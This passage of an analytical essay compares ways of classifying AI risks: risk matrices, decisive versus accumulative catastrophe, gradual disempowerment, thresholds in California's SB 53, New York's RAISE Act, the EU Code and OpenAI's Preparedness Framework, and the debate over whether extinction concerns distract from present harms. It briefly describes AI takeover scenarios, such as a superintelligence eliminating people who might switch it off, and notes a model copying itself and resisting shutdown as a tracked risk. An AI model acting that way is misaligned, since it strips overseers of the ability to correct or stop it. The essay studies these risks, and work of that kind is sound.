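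Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, especially when the more severe ones are less frequent. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain this with a four-cell matrix. It rates a risk high if both its likelihood and severity are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and each risk's two scores add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 gets a medium rating, but the product of its scores is 0.035. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 gets a low rating, although its product is 0.14, four times as large. With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random than to follow the matrix.

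Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a larger matrix on infections that Canadian patients could get from donated blood, where the more severe infections were generally rarer. The risks that shared the lowest rating differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, and the researchers produced a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections that fitted the trend. They advise people to keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than determine them.

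AI risks are harder to rank with a matrix than the risks of donated blood. Sætra and Danaher's examples range from an unlikely extreme harm to a very common lesser one, the pattern Cox warned about. Health officials could estimate how many donors carried each virus, but nobody has a record of past extinctions to count. A matrix can still help two people find out whether they disagree about probability or severity, but it is a poor way to decide which risk is greater.

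Sætra and Danaher concede that people can see even the attempt to measure risks objectively as political, because choosing which risks to discuss favours some groups and some visions of the future. They doubt that critics who see a sinister agenda behind talk of existential risk would ever fill in a matrix. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly criticises the "false precision" and "illusion of neutrality" of large hypothetical numbers, which it argues draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify.

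This objection has some force, because the half-year that the worked example assigns to each victim of biased software is a moral judgment, and a different figure would change the result. But a funder who refuses to use numbers still has to choose between projects, and an explicit figure at least gives the people affected something to dispute. Sætra and Danaher suggest that critics of existential risk could use the framework to argue that others give extinction too much weight.

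### Sudden and gradual paths to catastrophe

A matrix puts a catastrophe in the same cell whether it takes hours or decades. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes catastrophes by their causes and how they develop. A decisive risk is the possibility that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. The usual example is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms. An accumulative risk is the possibility that AI causes many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until another event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

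Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, called MISTER for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

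Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information, while faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into regional conflicts that grow into larger wars.

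The attack on the grids would be a disaster at any time. The scenario is accumulative because Kasirzadeh assumes that earlier damage has left societies unable to recover from the attack. Whether a catastrophe counts as accumulative therefore depends on the state of the world before the final event as well as on the event itself.

On this view, a catastrophe can be extremely severe without involving superintelligence or happening suddenly. Under the old labels, surveillance and unemployment are near-term issues and existential catastrophe is a long-term one, but here they can all belong to a single chain of events. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on the development of advanced AI to address decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate monitors that share information, as financial regulators do when they watch for a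 crisis spreading between banks.

Biological misuse fits the scheme badly. In the perfect storm it is one of several disruptions, but a single engineered pandemic could kill an enormous number of people in an otherwise stable society. Such a pandemic would be too abrupt for the accumulative path. It would also not be decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense, because human attackers would cause it with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. She allows that there may be other paths.

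One such path involves dangers that exist without AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it does not cause one directly. The standard example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or to develop worse weapons.

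Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can act in this way by changing who holds power and damaging the information people rely on. If American and Chinese leaders each believe the other is racing for better AI, they may cooperate less on other dangers and become more likely to fight. Technology companies have also grown strong enough to resist governments. During a 2021 dispute over an Australian law that would make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

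Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century is 1%, and that tension over AI raises it to 1.2%. AI would then add 0.2 percentage points to existential risk, but this contribution would not appear on a list of catastrophes that AI itself could cause. Indirect effects like this are the clearest link between current AI and extreme harm, because they require no new capabilities. The weakness of this approach is that almost anything that affects politics could count as a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say that they are not trying to estimate AI's net effect, and the same technology might reduce the risk of war or pandemics in other ways. Their argument gives reasons to look for indirect effects that raise risk, but it doesn't show that AI has made humanity less safe overall.

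*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to human disempowerment that might involve no war or collapse, and contrasts it with deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people fed and fairly content even where nobody votes. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century.

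If AI did nearly all this work more cheaply, that second protection would disappear and the first would weaken. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and countries would feel similar pressure from their rivals. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case in states that live on income from natural resources. It could pay everyone a generous income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

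Gradual disempowerment differs from a takeover because no AI system has to rebel. Each might do exactly what its owner asked. It also differs from Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, because the economy might be growing rapidly the whole time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless combines gradual disempowerment and the perfect storm under "gradual loss of control". It defines this risk by weakened resilience and a critical event that triggers catastrophe, then illustrates it with AI displacing workers until they can't afford to live. Someone who watched only for signs of breakdown could miss that a prosperous society was no longer under human control.

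### Could people recover, and how would anyone know?

The main objection to all these gradual paths is that people might repair the damage, since humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, given that economies and daily life largely recovered from the pandemic.

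Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason to expect the loss of control to last. Past regimes that neglected their people still relied on them, and this limited how badly a regime could behave before it fell. If machines grew the food, ran the ministries and policed the streets, a government could survive without its people's cooperation. But this path, though gradual, depends on AI that can replace almost all human labour, including that of soldiers and police, which is much more than biased software or today's chatbots can do.

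In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back long before then. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have recently gone on strike over AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

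It is fair to say that both papers give resistance too little emphasis, but they neglect it less than this criticism suggests. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-powered security forces could stop protests before they grew, and that countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. The machine-breakers are not an encouraging precedent either, since Jedlička notes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance might also make things worse. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on AI and people who have lost out to it, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

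The model is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and answers that the complexity makes the model more realistic. That may be true, but a realistic model can still be impossible to test. More usefully, she suggests monitoring for early warning signs and simulating how disruptions spread, though she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

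Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the shares of the economy that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. If AI grew much more capable and these figures barely moved, their argument would look weaker. But a falling labour share could have other causes, and none of the measures would show when a decline had become irreversible. Claims about decisive risks are no easier to test, since conclusive evidence of a takeover would come too late. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to find accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but this is not evidence that the two are equally likely.

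### Four risks under each proposal

Biological misuse is the hardest of the four risks below to place. It shares a cell of the matrix with AI takeover, even though preventing misuse means controlling what people can do with a model and preventing a takeover means controlling the model itself. Schemes based on paths separate the two but don't include dates or probabilities. A full description of a risk would need to combine a path with separate estimates of timing, likelihood and severity.

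| Proposal | Biased decision software | Slow erosion of human control | Takeover by misaligned AI | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, medium and long term, by feasibility and capability | Near-term | Near-term or medium-term, depending on the AI involved | Long-term, if it takes human-level AI | Near-term |
| Middle range, by scale and human control | Below the range | Within it | Above it | No clear place |
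| Window of 5 to 15 years | Already here | Partly within it | Depends on the forecast | Possible before it opens |
| Risk matrix | Very likely, lower impact | Likelihood unclear, impact moderate to extreme | Unlikely, very high impact | Unlikely, very high impact |
| Decisive or accumulative | Contributes to accumulative risk | Accumulative | Decisive | Contributes to accumulative risk, but a single attack fits neither |
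| Existential risk factor | Possibly, if it weakens trust in institutions | Yes | No, a direct source of risk | Yes, AI increases an existing danger |
| Gradual disempowerment | At most an early step | The central case | Outside it, as an abrupt takeover | Outside it, as misuse |

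## How do laws, official reports and AI companies sort the risks?

Official documents on advanced AI now mostly sort risks by what causes the harm, how large the harm could be, or what a model can do. The categories seldom refer to dates, which removes some of the old confusion. But the new terms have their own ambiguities, and some harms that people used to call near-term now fall outside the categories.

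### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

In November 2023, governments at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report on the subject. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, presented the first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, and divides the risks into three groups:

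- *Malicious use*: people use AI to do harm. The examples are fake content such as sexual images of real people, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks.
- *Malfunctions*: AI does harm that its users did not intend, through unreliable answers, bias or loss of control.
- *Systemic risks*: harm comes from the widespread use of AI. This group includes lost jobs, dependence on a few companies, the gap between countries in AI research, and damage to the environment, privacy and copyright.

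Every group contains both harms that have already happened and harms that might happen within a few years. For example, false legal advice from a chatbot is in the same group as humanity losing control of AI. Because the experts sorted the risks by cause, they could write one report even though they disagreed about when the most serious harms might arrive.

Officials also care about causes because different causes need different remedies. A government might deal with misuse by restricting who can use a model, and with lost jobs by changing its tax or welfare policy. But grouping risks by cause doesn't show how bad or how likely each one is. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for some kinds of bias. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the report, objects that reliability and safety are related but not the same. A program like COMPAS could give consistent scores, exactly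 as its designers intended, and still make worse mistakes about black defendants than about white ones.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same three groups but lists fewer risks. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, and adds a section on human autonomy, which covers weakened critical thinking and dependence on AI companions. The report explains that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, would assess the broader effects.

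The report still covers some present harms, such as fake sexual images. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made such images of them without their consent. It puts biological weapons in the same group as these images. The edition keeps or leaves out present harms depending on whether its writers connected them with the most advanced AI.

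Several critics of the old labels worked on the 2026 edition. Carina Prunkl was one of its two lead writers, and the wider team included Kasirzadeh, Bucknall and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The writers warn that their risk categories overlap and do not cover everything, and that including a risk does not mean they think it likely or severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, compares the main risks separately by strength of evidence and by severity, which is closer to what Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended.

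### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sorts risks mainly by severity. It requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with "catastrophic risk", which a State Assembly committee summarised as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to financial damage. The law sets the threshold for financial damage at more than $1 billion.

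The harm has to come from a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the model also has to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evading the control of its developer or user.

On Prunkl and Whittlestone's grid, the definition sets a numerical threshold for severity and a modest test of certainty, since the risk must be foreseeable. The law deals with capability indirectly, by applying only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It sets no date by which the harm must occur and no minimum duration.

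New York originally set a higher death threshold than California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared it with the Californian law. The New York act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore have passed California's threshold but not New York's.

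Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. An event that kills 60 people now meets New York's threshold, which it did not before, but no new discovery about AI prompted the change. The figure is a political choice, though lawmakers have to set one and developers benefit when two states use the same one.

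California's minimum is also low for something called "catastrophic". The catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about would kill more than 820 million people at today's population, over 16 million times that minimum. A low threshold makes sense for a law that mainly requires companies to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents, since these duties cost much less than a ban. But someone who reads that a company has assessed its "catastrophic risks" can't tell whether it considered human extinction or an accident about as deadly as an airliner crash.

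The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide that helps makers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers who sign it have to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The list sets no minimum number of deaths, and it can cover discrimination because it includes fundamental rights.

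In practice, companies can work from a shorter list. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with the EU Code and the Californian law. The framework names four categories, none of which is about discrimination: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code singles out the same four.

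| Document | Term | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure |
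| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

"Systemic" now has at least three meanings, so two officials could agree to prioritise systemic risks and mean different things. In their international report, Bengio and colleagues use it for harms that result from the widespread use of AI across society. They note that the AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. OpenAI uses it for anything that is either catastrophic under Californian law or systemic under EU law. A single terrorist who got a model's help with a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk under the AI Act but a malicious-use risk in the international report. Mass unemployment would be systemic in the international report but is not among OpenAI's four categories.

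### OpenAI's five tests

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has more explicit criteria than any of these laws. It lists five tests for deciding which dangerous abilities the company should track most closely in its models. A risk has to pass all five, and each test roughly matches one of the four dimensions.

- *Plausible* (certainty): OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from advanced AI to severe harm. It doesn't have to show that the harm is likely.
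- *Measurable* (certainty): there are tests of a model's abilities, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
- *Severe* (extremity): the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new* (capabilities): people could not cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
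- *Instantaneous or irremediable* (impacts): people feel the harm at once when it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The match is loosest for "measurable", which is about whether a company can detect a danger in advance. People can be certain that a harm is occurring and still be unable to predict it from tests on a single model. The last test combines speed and permanence, much as Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimension of impacts combined when a harm starts with how long it lasts. The combination causes fewer problems here because a risk has to meet only one of the two conditions, so a slow harm still qualifies if it is irreversible. "Instantaneous" also doesn't mean soon, so an attack in 2060 could qualify.

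OpenAI judges that cyberattacks, AI that improves itself and help with biological weapons pass all five tests. Biased sentencing software would fail at least two, because it doesn't kill thousands of people and courts were using it long before 2021. The slow erosion of human control over institutions might count as severe and irremediable, but it would probably fail the measurability test. A laboratory can test whether a model answers questions about viruses, but testing the model alone couldn't show whether a court in fifteen years will still have staff who can judge a case without it.

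The requirement to measure a risk can keep even potentially disastrous risks off a company's main list. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it could not fully study them without access to classified information. It also put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on that list, because it thought the scenarios needed more work. A company can reasonably decline to set a threshold it cannot check, but a risk's absence from the main list then does not mean that the company considers it small.

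OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole, though it would keep investigating political manipulation by other means. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised this decision. It argued that no response by society could deal with the highest levels of persuasive ability described in the framework's first version, and that the purpose of such a document is to watch for dangers long before they arrive.

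A year later, "harmful manipulation" was one of the four categories in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. Because of the EU's list, the company's public commitments again included a risk that its own tests had excluded. The risk returned only in part, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. The company also continues to use both documents, which set different thresholds. An incident that killed 200 people would count under the document for regulators but would not qualify as "severe harm" under the other.

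For risks on the main list, OpenAI sets thresholds by what a model can do. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

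Capability thresholds have an advantage over dates, because nobody had to predict in 2025 when a model would reach them. Their weakness is that the company can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached that level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, so it was not improvising a way around its rules. Still, outsiders could not hold OpenAI to the original terms as they could with a law, because the threshold was a promise the company had made to itself.

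### Harms below the threshold

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate relatives' voices and take $1,000 from each of two million people. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's threshold for a catastrophe, but it doesn't meet the state's definition because it comes from two million separate incidents. It is also far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A hiring program that unfairly rejects a million applicants would not meet California's definition either, because it injures nobody in the sense the law requires.

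Other laws can still cover harms that fall below these thresholds. The law firm Fisher Phillips observes that most state AI laws and bills in the United States deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in addressing only catastrophic harm. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, notes that states have also been considering rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Fraud was illegal long before AI.

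Slow harms are less well covered. Separate laws can deal with a biased hiring program, a deceptive chatbot and an insecure power grid, but accumulative risk comes from how such harms combine, and a regulator who looks for single incidents will miss the combination. The gradual loss of human control might never produce an incident. Bengio and colleagues do cover effects on jobs and human autonomy, but their report makes no recommendations, whereas the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act determine what companies have to do.

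### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, wrote that it was originally meant to tackle dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and partly to address social risks such as misinformation and bias. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

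In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said others were dealing with.

Officials and critics disagreed about whether the new name marked a change in focus. In a statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said the name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". Fortune reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also insisted its focus had been on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which had included social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply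 concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, as "deeply concerned".

Both accounts may be partly right, since an institute can have bias in its mandate without spending much time on it. If so, the renaming changed the daily work less than the critics feared. It still mattered, because people who wanted the institute to study bias can no longer cite its stated purpose. Ministers announced the new name and the new scope together, so the name did not cause the scope. But it makes the scope look natural, because biased software is much easier to see as a safety problem than as a security problem.

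The labels "near-term" and "long-term" would not have helped anyone predict which subjects the institute kept. Fraud, child sexual abuse and bias are all present harms, but the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse when it said it would not focus on bias. The government separated harms that criminals or hostile states inflict from harms that ordinary institutions cause when they use AI. Someone worried about both biased software and loss of control could reasonably object to this division, because either could happen without a criminal or hostile state.

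A year later, the second international report also dropped bias. The institute helps run that report's secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content and gave their own reasons, so the timing does not show that one decision led to the other.

### The dispute over "frontier AI"

The Californian law, OpenAI's documents and the international report all use the word "frontier" for the most advanced AI. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that the term was central to the Bletchley summit, and that the choice of terms can affect policy agendas and how well laws work.

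Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that the term "frontier AI" is harmful and that people should reject it. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because, in American history, the idea of open land waiting for settlers helped to excuse imperialism and exploitation. The essay warns that the same could happen with AI. A company that describes itself as exploring a frontier suggests that nobody already has a claim to what it finds there, but writers and artists may say they have a claim to the work used in its training data.

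The "frontier" metaphor may well make the companies look good, but it is hard to show that it has changed what they do or what governments allow. SB 53 would impose the same duties if its text said "large" models instead of "frontier" models. The word has a clearer effect on the scope of research. Bengio and colleagues defined their subject as risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded bias and privacy.

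*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for keeping the term "frontier AI" because it is very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, the focus of much current policy. New dangers are likely to appear in those models first, so an official with a small budget for testing has good reason to start there. The post adds that policy should also cover models behind the frontier, because they could be dangerous too.

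That qualification matters because a model does not become less dangerous when better ones overtake it. A model a few months behind the leaders may give an attacker the same help that the leading model gave a few months earlier, at a lower price and perhaps as a downloadable file that nobody can recall. California avoids a moving definition by setting a fixed threshold of computing power, but a model above it will legally remain a frontier model long after it is obsolete, and better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model below it. The term is useful for choosing which models to test first, but it is a poor name for a kind of risk.

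## Do the two sets of concerns compete, and can their advocates cooperate?

When the UK's AI institute and the international report stopped covering bias, they gave critics a new reason to argue that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford made this "distraction argument" in 2016, and it became far more common in 2023.

In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* replied in June with an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial at length, including its conclusion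 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns articles and interviews of this kind into an argument with explicit premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm that AI does today.

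The argument is most convincing when it concerns something scarce, such as legislative time. If a legislature has time for ten hearings on AI this year, each hearing on loss of control leaves one fewer for hiring software. AI companies would probably rather discuss rules for systems they haven't built than for those they sell, and people rejected by hiring software have few lobbyists. Present harms could therefore get less attention even if everyone who warned of extinction was sincere.

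People still make the argument. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He wanted more discussion of jobs, and of policies that would encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. But he also said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethics researcher whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk a "ghost story". If Whittaker is right, any attention to it is wasted. Mollick's position is harder to defend, because he accepts that the risk deserves some attention and so has to show that it gets too much.

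Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking attention away from its concerns. His impression may not be neutral, because he works mainly on AI safety and relied on his own reading and conversations. In the other direction, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the US administration that officials are reluctant to listen to warnings about extinction.

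Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives did sign the extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but his job doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound. These arguments weaken the usual explanation of why attention would shift, but finding out whether it did requires data.

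### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström offers a simple model in which AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring fields that together make up a larger one, all work on AI's effects on society. If the attention and money for the larger field are fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But the growth of AI safety might persuade people that the larger field matters, and so increase the total. AI ethics benefits if the total grows by more than AI safety's gain.

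Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on AI and society, 60 about ethics and 40 about safety. After an alarming open letter, the number about safety rises to 70. If the total stays at 100, the number about ethics falls to 30. If public interest raises the total to 150, ethics gets 80 articles, 20 more than before, although its share falls from 60% to 53%. In that case, a researcher who looks at the share will conclude that safety is crowding ethics out, while one who counts articles will conclude the opposite. The additional articles also have to replace something, so they could reduce coverage of subjects unrelated to AI.

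Häggström thinks only evidence can show which version is right. The answer may differ for public concern, media coverage, money and talent, and lawmakers' time, since some of these can grow more easily than others.

### Public concern

The largest test of whether the two sets of concerns compete measured concern among the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants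 then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their estimated effect on those ratings. The P value is adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

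| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
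| Impact | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is significant. The negative estimate, a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance, but the fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

A bigger problem is that a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislature doesn't have time for a hearing on each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, official agendas and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

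A much smaller experiment had a similar result. Friedrich (2023), in *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which subject came first. The participants were students, according to BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* People who worried more about one subject tended to worry more about the other (correlation 0.28). Those who thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias and more supportive of policies against it.

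That last finding is weak evidence that worry about one danger increases support for dealing with the other. Friedrich measured three attitudes (how serious the problem was, support for policy and support for research funding) in each direction, and only one of the six effects was significant. If the headings had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26%. The experiment is more useful as a second study that did not find that concern about one danger distracts from the other, though with 82 people it could have missed a modest effect.

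*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between dangers, which neither of those experiments did. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but even they ranked it only fourth.

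This study tested what moves people to sign a petition or contact a politician, not whether one concern displaces another. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public thinks of little except extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about extinction, so the result did not favor their own cause. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more with dangers that resemble their own experience, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

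### Media coverage, money and talent

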